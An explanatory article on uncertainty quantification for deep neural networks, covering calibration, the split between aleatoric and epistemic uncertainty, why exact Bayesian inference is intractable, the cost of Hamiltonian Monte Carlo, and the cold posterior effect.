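# Uncertainty quantification for deep neural networks: why exact Bayesian inference does not scale and what is used instead

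## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain?

Uncertainty quantification measures how far a prediction may be wrong. The measure can be a probability, a variance, an interval or a set of possible answers. Deep neural networks need such a measure because they return an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in their training data. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic system that refers doubtful cases to a doctor, and a car that warns its driver to take over when bad weather makes its estimate of the road unreliable. Both systems need a number that is high when the network is likely to be wrong and low otherwise.

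Probability theory's standard method for calculating that number is Bayesian inference, which David MacKay and Radford Neal worked out for neural networks in the 1990s. It requires averaging over every possible setting of the network, which nobody can do exactly for a network of useful size. Practitioners therefore use substitutes. Some approximate the Bayesian answer, and others start from different principles.

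### Why the network's own output is not enough

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It passes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the outputs fit the known answers. The computer repeatedly uses calculus to find the direction in which changing each weight reduces the loss, then takes a small step that way. This procedure, called gradient descent, ends with one setting of the weights.

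When the task is to predict a quantity such as a house price (regression), the usual output is a single number with no hint of its likely error. A classifier looks better equipped. Its last layer produces a score zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A network's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. The network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Outputs that have the form of probabilities may not meet this condition, so it has to be checked against data.

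*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average and was mostly too high. The likely cause is the loss. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can lower this loss further only by pushing the confidence on those examples towards 1. During part of one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on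 the same images rose.

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as a remedy. It divides all the scores by one constant T before the softmax, with T chosen on data held back from training. This leaves every classification unchanged, and it cut the 16.5 points to 1.3.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image networks are underconfident, rather than overconfident, on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of test images, but its confidence was 9.4 points too low; temperature scaling reduced the gap to 1.6. Temperature scaling is still reliable only on data like those used to choose T. On heavily corrupted images, it made another of the newer networks worse calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same weakness in models pretrained on satellite images, whose calibration error under heavy simulated cloud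 averaged 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Training an extra output to estimate the network's own error does not solve the problem either. In *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026), such an output, trained until its loss could fall no further, was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on new ones.

Far from the training data, a ReLU network's overconfidence comes from its architecture, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. A point that moves outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the lead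 of the fastest-growing score over the others increases without limit and the softmax confidence tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights, and dividing the scores by a temperature does not prevent it.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded, but the trained networks still behaved much as it would suggest. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise.

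### Chance and ignorance

A probability of one half can describe two different situations. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty both times. A dictionary would resolve the uncertainty about the word, but watching more tosses of a fair coin would not help predict the next one.

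The coin illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even with more data of the same kind. The Swahili word illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and which more data could reduce. The difference matters whenever someone can act on it. Suppose a hospital can pay experts to label another thousand scans. If it picks the scans with the highest total uncertainty, many will be scans on which the experts themselves disagree, and the network will learn little from them.

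### Bayes' rule and the model average

Ordinary training keeps a single setting w of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well and give different answers elsewhere. Bayesian inference keeps them all and assigns a probability to each. It begins with a prior p(w), which expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and updates it on the training data D by Bayes' rule:

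p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The term p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the answers in the training data. Settings that fit well gain probability and settings that fit badly lose it. The denominator p(D) is the numerator summed over all settings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result, p(w | D), is the posterior. A prediction for a new input x then averages the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

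p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

The Bayesian model average is the average of a network's predictions over all possible settings of its weights, with each setting weighted by its posterior probability. It is as sharp as any single prediction where the plausible settings agree, and more spread out where they disagree. Computing it exactly means integrating over every weight, which is infeasible for a modern network with millions or billions of them. In practice, people average the predictions of a handful of networks meant to represent the posterior.

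*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) uses a coin toss to show what the prior does. The only unknown is the coin's chance of heads, and the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After N tosses with s heads, the model average gives a probability of (s + 1) / (N + 2) for heads on the next toss. After one toss that lands heads, this probability is 2/3, whereas using the observed frequency alone would give 1, which is certainty after a single toss.

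The formula gives a probability of 1/2 for heads both before any toss and after 100 tosses with 50 heads. But the standard deviation of the distribution over the coin's chance of heads shrinks from 0.29 to 0.05. After the 100 tosses, nearly all the ignorance about the coin is gone, and what remains is the randomness of the toss. The model average combines these two kinds of uncertainty, so separating them requires looking at the spread of the predictions being averaged.

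### Splitting the total

For regression the separation follows from an identity in elementary statistics, the law of total variance. Take five models, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the noise around it. Their means for some input are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and each gives a noise variance of 4. The means average 10 and lie at squared distances 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 from it, which average 2. So

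total variance = average noise variance + variance of the means = 4 + 2 = 6

The 4 is the aleatoric part and the 2 is the epistemic part. If more data brought the five models into agreement, the total would fall to 4 and stay there.

Classification uses entropy in place of variance. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits; it is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out the standard identity:

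entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the models + mutual information

The average entropy counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model is right. In every row below, the models' average probability for "yes" is 50%.

| Probability of "yes" across the models | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
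|---|---|---|---|
| all 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| half 40%, half 60% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| half 10%, half 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| half 0%, half 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is the fair coin, and the bottom row is the Swahili word. The second row shows a weakness of mutual information that Gillis and Trappenberg point out. It is almost zero when models really disagree but each model's prediction is uncertain.

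Researchers disagree even about the bottom row. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, observe that one school calls it maximal epistemic uncertainty, because the models could not disagree more, while another calls it close to minimal, because only two candidates are left. The second school would reserve the maximum for a belief spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 100%, for which the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question the two entropy measures and whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts should add up. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variances computed class by class, but this does not settle the disagreement over the bottom row, since variance is also largest when belief is split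 between 0 and 100%.

A deeper objection is that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on choices made before any data arrive. Two classes may overlap heavily on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added, so uncertainty that looked like chance was due to a missing feature. The choice of model class has a similar effect. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error, however many points are collected. Kirchhof and colleagues find that some researchers call this error aleatoric because no straight line removes it, while others call it epistemic because a curve would.

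The phrase "more data" is also ambiguous. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a problem with two locations. All training data come from location 0, where the labels are coin tosses, but the task is to predict the label at location 1, which a hidden bit determines. One observation at location 1 would reveal the bit, while a million more at location 0 would reveal nothing about it. The uncertainty about the label is entirely epistemic when measured by mutual information, but none of it is epistemic under the common definition, which says that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

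Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on a wide range of methods in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ordered the inputs in nearly the same way. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes much of the confusion to having too few terms, since researchers want to name more than two quantities. A decomposition is best read as a description of a particular set of models with particular inputs, not as a property of the photograph or the patient.

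### How to judge an uncertainty estimate

Nobody can observe the correct uncertainty of a single prediction, so uncertainty estimates have to be tested over many predictions. For intervals, the basic measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the interval. A set of 90% intervals should cover 90% of outcomes, though the average can hide much lower coverage for particular groups. Interval width has to be reported as well, because an interval can have excellent coverage and still be too wide to be useful, as with a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will lie between −60 and +60 degrees.

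For classifiers the usual number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − confidence in bin m|

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while the other 400 have confidence 0.6 and 60% are right, the ECE is 600/1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.06. The 16.5 points given above for the deep network are its ECE with 15 bins. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel within a bin, so ECE tends to understate miscalibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore also reports the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened.

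A model can also have a low ECE when its predictions are uninformative. Suppose it rains on half the days in some town, and a weather model outputs a 50% chance of rain every day. Its ECE is zero, but its forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. A second model that outputs 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, with rain following at exactly those rates, does show this, yet its ECE is also zero.

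Negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, distinguishes the two forecasts. With natural logarithms, the constant forecast scores 0.69 per day and the informative one 0.33. On average, only the true probabilities achieve the lowest possible score. Misplaced certainty is penalized heavily. A forecast that gives a probability of 1% to something that then happens scores 4.6, and one that gives it a probability of zero scores infinity.

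The remaining test is whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. Evaluators mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compute the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, with low confidence as the uncertainty score, reached 0.85 against images of house numbers. Even so, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

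A method can be well calibrated and still fail this test. Grefsrud and colleagues generated two-dimensional data from a formula, so that they knew the true class probabilities everywhere, and tried six methods, four of them built on neural networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated on test points from the same source. On points far outside the training data, the two methods without a neural network became more uncertain. None of the four network methods did so consistently, and three of them gave an uncertainty of about zero there. These were small artificial problems, and the researchers warn against generalising from them. But a test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains hardly any remote points, so errors there have little effect on an average over the test set.

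## Why can the Bayesian calculation not be done exactly for a large network?

Bayes' rule has an exact solution for some models, and linear regression is the standard example. Suppose the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, xᵀw, with d weights, and each observed outcome is this sum plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let the prior on each weight also be Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance α². If X is the table of training inputs, one row per example, and y the list of outcomes, the posterior is a Gaussian with

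covariance S = (XᵀX / σ² + I / α²)⁻¹

mean m = S Xᵀy / σ²

where I is the identity matrix. The prediction for a new input x is Gaussian too, with mean xᵀm and variance σ² + xᵀSx. The σ² is the aleatoric part and xᵀSx the epistemic part.

For example, suppose the model has a single weight, σ² and α² are both 1, and there are nine observations, all at x = 1, with an average outcome of 2. Then S = 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1 and m = 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. The variance of a new prediction is 1.1 at x = 1 and 11 at x = 10. The model's predictions therefore become less certain farther from the data, unlike those of the ReLU networks in the previous section.

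Most of the computing time goes to inverting a d × d matrix, where d is the number of weights. This takes time proportional to d³. For a thousand weights, that is about a billion operations, which a laptop can do easily.

The solution exists because the logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic function. Adding the log of the prior to the log of the likelihood gives another quadratic, so the posterior is also a Gaussian, whose normalising constant is known. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) lists a few other pairings of prior and model that work this way, called conjugate pairings, but neural networks are not among them.

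### The integral in the denominator

Even a network with one hidden unit breaks the pattern. Let its output be v · tanh(u · x), where u and v are the two weights and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function. The squared error (y − v · tanh(u · x))² is not quadratic in u and v, so the posterior is not Gaussian, and no other standard formula fits it. The denominator of Bayes' rule, known as the evidence, is

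p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) · p(w) dw

and for a network this integral has no closed form.

A computer can calculate the numerator, p(D | w) · p(w), for any one setting of the weights by running the network over the training data. It can then compare two settings and find that one is, say, a thousand times as probable as the other. But it can't calculate the actual probability of either without the total over all settings.

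Evaluating a function on a grid, the textbook way to approximate its integral, fails in high dimensions. Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*. A grid with m + 1 points along each axis has (m + 1)^d points for d weights. At ten points per weight, ten weights need ten billion evaluations, and a million weights need 10^1,000,000. With the trapezoidal rule, halving the error takes 2^(d/2) times as many points, which is a factor of about 10¹⁵ for 100 weights.

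Random sampling avoids this growth. The error of an average over n independent samples shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so four times as many samples halve it. But it is hard to sample from a network's posterior, and drawing weights from the prior until some fit the data is not feasible. With 40,000 photographs in ten classes, a network that gives every class equal probability assigns the correct labels a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, while one that gives each correct label 90% assigns them about 10⁻¹⁸³⁰. Weights that fit the data this well dominate the integral, but the chance of drawing them from the prior is negligible.

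One could also approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, but a Gaussian over d weights needs a covariance matrix with d² entries. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of ResNet-18, a common image network, with 11.2 million weights. The covariance matrix for this network would have about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 500 terabytes at four bytes each. A large data centre could hold that, and only half needs storing because the matrix is symmetric. But the full matrix for a network with a billion weights would take 4 million terabytes, and the approximation would still have only one peak.

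### Many peaks, most of them copies

A network's posterior has many peaks, or modes, and a large share of them are copies of one another. In a hidden layer of H tanh units, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output, and there are H! ways to order the units. Since tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit doesn't change the output either, which multiplies the number of equivalent settings by 2^H. A layer of two units therefore has 2 × 4 = 8 equivalent settings. In *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) calculate that a layer of 128 units has 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴.

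ReLU units have a continuous version of this symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c does not change the output, so every setting of the weights has infinitely many equivalents. These fit the data equally well, but a Gaussian prior gives them different probabilities because it depends on the size of the weights. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) lists both rescaling and reordering among the sources of artificial modes that complicate the posterior.

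These copies are less of an obstacle to exact inference than they seem, because they make identical predictions. Averaging over all of them gives the same answer as averaging over one representative of each set. Wiese and colleagues prove this for networks with finitely many copies, such as those built from tanh units. A sampler therefore loses nothing by staying within one copy. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) points out a smaller problem, which is that a sampler wastes computing time whenever it moves from one copy to another.

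The modes that matter are those that compute different functions. One setting of the weights might recognise boats by their hulls and another by the water around them. Both could fit the training photographs perfectly but classify a boat on a trailer differently. The Bayesian model average should include both, weighted by their posterior probability, but nobody knows in advance how many such modes there are or where they lie.

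### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior without knowing p(D). Its simplest form, the random-walk Metropolis algorithm, makes a small random change to the weights and compares the numerator of Bayes' rule before and after. If the numerator has risen, the algorithm accepts the change. If it has fallen to, for example, a third of its previous value, the algorithm accepts the change with probability one third and otherwise keeps the current weights. The acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of the two posterior densities, and p(D) cancels from that ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

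MCMC can need a very long run to explore a distribution. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) gives an example with two strongly correlated variables, whose distribution is a narrow ridge about ten times as long as it is wide. The sampler rejects most steps much larger than the ridge's width because they land off the ridge. Ten steps of about that width would cover the length if they all went in the same direction, but random steps often cancel out, so the walk needs around 100.

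Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, gives the walk momentum. Neal's picture is a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the setting of the weights w, and the height of the surface is

U(w) = −log [ p(D | w) · p(w) ]

so that probable settings lie in the valleys. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a random momentum r, with one component per weight, from a standard Gaussian. This is a push in a random direction.
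2. Follow the puck for L small steps of size ε. Each of these "leapfrog" steps updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half:

   r ← r − (ε/2) · ∇U(w)

   w ← w + ε · r

   r ← r − (ε/2) · ∇U(w)

∇U(w) is the slope of the surface at w.
3. Compare the total energy, U(w) + |r|²/2, at the start and end. If it has not risen, accept the new weights. If it has risen by δ, accept them with probability exp(−δ). If you reject them, count the old weights again as the next sample.

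A real puck would conserve its energy exactly, so the third step would always accept. The computed path deviates slightly because its steps have a finite size, and the accept-or-reject rule corrects for this error. Take a single weight whose posterior is a standard Gaussian, so that U = w²/2, and start at w = 0 with r = 1 and ε = 0.3. One leapfrog step leads to w = 0.3 and r = 0.955. The energy rises from 0.5 to 0.501, so the chance of acceptance is 99.9%. On one of Neal's longer paths, the energy rises by 0.41 and the chance of acceptance is 66%.

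HMC requires a lot of computation because of the gradient ∇U(w). The log-likelihood is a sum over all training examples, so each leapfrog step has to run every example forward and backward through the network. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small random batch instead. With 40,960 images in batches of 80, one pass through the data (an epoch) yields 512 weight updates in ordinary training but only one leapfrog step in HMC.

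HMC would lose its guarantee if it used batches. The noise in the slope disturbs the energy along the path, and the acceptance test requires the exact value of U, which depends on every example. Samplers that use batches usually skip the test and accept some bias in return for speed. Sommer and colleagues prove for one such method that when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, it pulls the samples away from the true posterior.

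The number of weights, d, also limits the step size, ε. Under the simplifying assumption that the weights are independent and have the same distribution, each adds a small error to the energy, and the variance of the total error grows as d · ε⁴. The step size must therefore shrink as d^(−1/4) to keep the acceptance rate from collapsing. *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (Beskos, Pillai and colleagues, 2010) proves this scaling and finds that the most efficient acceptance rate is 65.1%.

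Ten thousand times as many weights require only ten times as many leapfrog steps, whereas the number of steps a random walk needs grows in proportion to d. HMC works much less well on large networks than this scaling suggests, because real posteriors are less regular than the one in the theorem. The step size has to be small enough for the narrowest direction of the posterior, while the whole path has to be long enough to cross the widest. In a trained network these two widths differ greatly, so each path needs many steps.

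### What the largest attempt cost

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC at a scale nobody had tried before. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and they say they do not propose HMC for practical use. Their main network was a ResNet-20 with roughly 270,000 weights, about a fortieth of the number in ResNet-18. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

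They had to adapt the network to the method. They replaced the ReLU with a smooth function, which raised the acceptance rate. They also replaced batch normalisation, a common component that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and dropped the usual random flips and crops of the training images because these would have made U random.

The number of leapfrog steps per sample is the path length divided by the step size. Izmailov and colleagues set the path length to π/2 times the standard deviation of the prior, which would give an independent sample if the posterior were a round Gaussian as wide as the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5, the path length is 0.70248. At their step size of 0.00001, a single sample takes 70,248 steps, each requiring a full pass through the data.

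Larger steps would have required less computation, but they lowered the acceptance rate too much. In short test runs, the rate averaged 72% at the chosen step size, 46% at five times that size, 22% at ten times and 12.5% at fifty times.

The full experiment used three separate runs, called chains. Each chain discarded its first 50 samples, to give it time to settle, and kept the next 240. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step took one pass through the data, so the three chains made about 61 million passes. Ordinary training of the same network took 500. The experiment therefore needed as much computation as about 120,000 ordinary training runs, for a small network and 40,960 small images. On 512 of Google's TPU chips, each sample took about an hour, so each chain took about twelve days.

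### How close it came to the exact posterior

HMC gives the exact posterior only in the limit of an infinitely long run, and a finite run can at best pass tests that a bad one would fail. The usual test, R-hat, compares the variance of a quantity across all chains pooled with its average variance within each chain. R-hat is close to 1 when all the chains have explored the same region, and it rises when they are stuck in different regions, because pooling them then adds variance.

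Izmailov and colleagues calculated R-hat for every class probability on the CIFAR-10 test images, and 91% of the values were below 1.1. For a second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, 98% were below 1.1. The results were worse for the weights, where most values were below 1.1 but some were very large, so the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions over the weights.

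Symmetry could explain part of this gap, because two chains in different copies of the same mode have different weights but make identical predictions. It can't explain the 9% of predicted probabilities that failed, so the chains had found somewhat different functions. A direct comparison supports this. One chain and the average of the other two chose the same class for 94% of the test images, but for only 86% once the images had been corrupted with noise, blur and similar distortions. Some of that disagreement comes from having finitely many samples, but it means that the reference is least certain on the unfamiliar inputs where people most want to know the Bayesian answer.

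There is also evidence that the chains explored the posterior well. When the researchers plotted the posterior on a plane through three samples from one chain, the samples lay in what looked like three separate peaks. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so these were probably connected through dimensions that the plot leaves out. For the same amount of computing, two or three chains gave only slightly better predictions than one.

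None of these tests can detect a region that all three chains missed. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that such a region could in theory hold most of the posterior probability. Their samples are the best available approximation of a modern network's posterior, but they may not represent it accurately.

No larger run with full-dataset gradients appears to have followed. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites the 60 million epochs as its reason for using a biased sampler that needs less computation. The sampler in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) explores the posteriors of small networks much faster than HMC-based methods do, but it also needs the whole dataset for each step. When Sommer and colleagues moved to ResNet-18, to a language model with 10.8 million weights and to an image model with 22 million, they switched to batches, and the sampling was no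 longer exact.

### Every prediction costs more too

Sampling happens only once, but the model average requires extra computation for every prediction, because each stored sample is a complete network and the input has to pass through all of them. With the 720 samples from the CIFAR-10 experiment, each photograph requires 720 passes. The samples also take up 720 times the memory of one network, which for ResNet-18 would be 32 gigabytes instead of 45 megabytes.

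One can keep fewer samples, but the average becomes noisier. The standard error of a probability averaged over n independent samples is at most 0.5/√n, which is about 0.02 for 720 samples and 0.16 for ten. Successive samples from one chain resemble each other, so the real errors are somewhat larger.

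## Would the exact Bayesian answer be worth having?

There is some evidence that the exact posterior of a large network predicts badly. If it does, computing it would not help, even if faster computers and better algorithms one day make that possible.

If the true weights were drawn at random from the prior, and the labels were drawn at random from the network's own probabilities, no method would predict better on average from the same data than exact Bayesian averaging. But nobody thinks photographs are labelled this way, and researchers choose the usual prior, an independent Gaussian on each weight, mostly for convenience. Exact inference can predict badly when its assumptions are wrong, so researchers have to test by experiment whether the exact answer is a good one.

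### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared the posterior with sharpened versions of itself. They introduced a temperature T and sampled from the tempered posterior

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) · p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At lower temperatures it is "cold", or more concentrated on the most probable weights. If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as probable at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most probable setting. Cooling is equivalent to counting every training example 1/T times, apart from a change in the width of the prior. A Bayesian would call this a mistake, because it treats the data as stronger evidence than they are.

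Their main test used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with random flips and crops of the training images and a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight. The sampler used batches of 128 images and ran for 1,500 epochs, saving 27 networks, and they averaged the networks' predictions. They repeated the test at a range of temperatures, and did the same with a network that classified film reviews.

At T = 1 the average predicted worse than one ordinarily trained network, which got 92.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood both improved greatly once T fell below 0.1. The improvement lasted down to T = 0.0001, where the average beat the single network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues found that several earlier papers had also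 cooled their posteriors, one of them through a programming mistake, and they knew of no published deep Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

They concluded that if the true posterior predicts worse than ordinary training, approximating it more accurately, as researchers had spent years trying to do, does not help.

An inaccurate sampler could also produce such a result, so Wenzel and colleagues checked theirs. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, its results closely matched those of HMC and cooling gave no benefit. Varying the batch size between 32 and 256 made little difference on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough and that the prior was the more likely cause.

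### The reply from HMC

The long HMC runs described in the previous section led Izmailov and colleagues to a different conclusion. They compared HMC at T = 1 with one ordinarily trained network and with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classified correctly.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
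|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| HMC at T = 1 | 89.6 | 70.9 |

HMC had the best accuracy and likelihood on the clean images, on CIFAR-100 and on the film reviews. On the reviews, T = 1 gave HMC its best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures tested, from 0.03 to 10, although slightly colder posteriors were better calibrated.

The individual HMC samples were not especially good. For some test images, some samples gave the correct class a probability close to 1, while others gave it a probability close to 0. Averaging these overconfident predictions produced moderate, well-calibrated probabilities.

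HMC was also a little better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. With low confidence as the uncertainty score, its AUROC was 0.857 against CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 against house numbers, while the ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A detector designed for this task scored 0.882 and 0.991, so HMC, the best available posterior, was still far behind it on house numbers.

The HMC experiment shows that Bayesian averaging gives higher accuracy than ordinary training when neither uses augmentation, but it does not show an advantage over ordinary training as people usually do it. HMC could not use random flips and crops, so Izmailov and colleagues trained the other methods without them too, on 40,960 images. The single network of Wenzel and colleagues, trained with augmentation on 50,000 images, scored 92.2%, higher than the 89.6% for HMC.

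### Why does cooling help?

Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. They reran the CIFAR-10 experiment using the original code, with and without augmentation.

| Training images | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With flips and crops | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Without | 86.9% | 85.2% |

Cooling raised accuracy by 3.7 points with data augmentation and lowered it by 1.7 points without it. A plausible reason is that a flipped photograph carries some new information, but the usual formula counts each original image only once. The posterior then gives the data too little weight, and cooling increases that weight. Nobody knows how much weight is right, because a photograph and its mirror image are not two independent observations.

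Data augmentation can't be the only cause of the effect. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the effect disappeared without augmentation on CIFAR-10 and on house-number images, but they also produced it in other ways. Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, cite a study in which cooling still helped with a likelihood designed to account for augmentation.

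Laurence Aitchison proposed another explanation in 2020, which is that image collections have unusually clean labels because their makers discard pictures on which labellers disagree. Suppose a picture enters the collection only if S people independently give it the same label. If the network gives that label probability p, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S. The likelihood should then use p^S in place of p, which is the same as cooling the likelihood to T = 1/S.

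Noci and colleagues tested this idea by using a trained network as an artificial labeller. They drew S labels for each image from the network's output probabilities and kept the image only if all S matched. Filtering the training images alone produced no cold posterior effect, but filtering the test images as well did. So curation can cause the effect, but it probably didn't cause the original one, since CIFAR-10 is curated and showed no effect without augmentation.

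A related explanation is that the likelihood overstates the noise in the labels. In the linear regression from the previous section, the assumed noise variance was 1, and the posterior for the single weight had mean 1.8 and variance 0.1. If the noise variance is really 0.1, the correct posterior has mean 1.98 and variance 0.011. Cooling the first posterior to T = 0.11 gives it the right variance, but its mean stays at 1.8. Noci and colleagues cite work by Ben Adlam and others that found a cold posterior effect of this kind in Gaussian process regression. That model's posterior has an exact formula, so the effect can occur without sampling errors.

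They can still contribute to it. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) examines an approximation that ignores correlations between weights and finds Gaussian examples in which a suitable cold temperature restores the exact Bayesian predictions. Cooling helps there even though nothing is wrong with the exact posterior.

### How much is the prior to blame?

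Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights for ResNet-20 from their prior and looked at the predictions. Each random network put most of its probability on the same few classes, whatever the image. Few people would say this describes their beliefs about photographs before seeing any labels. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect.

Noci and colleagues tested this more directly. The log posterior contains one log-likelihood term for each training example but only one log-prior, so the prior matters more when there are fewer examples. They trained on random subsets of the house numbers, without augmentation. Cooling did not help on the full set of about 73,000 images, but it did help on subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, and it helped more as the subsets got smaller. This suggests that the prior is the problem. It also counts against curation as the main cause, because a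 random subset is as carefully curated as the full set, so the best temperature would be the same for both if curation determined it.

In a toy problem where a straight line best separates two clusters of points, the ordinary posterior gave a more complicated boundary than the cold posterior. Gaussian priors may therefore give too much weight to complicated functions.

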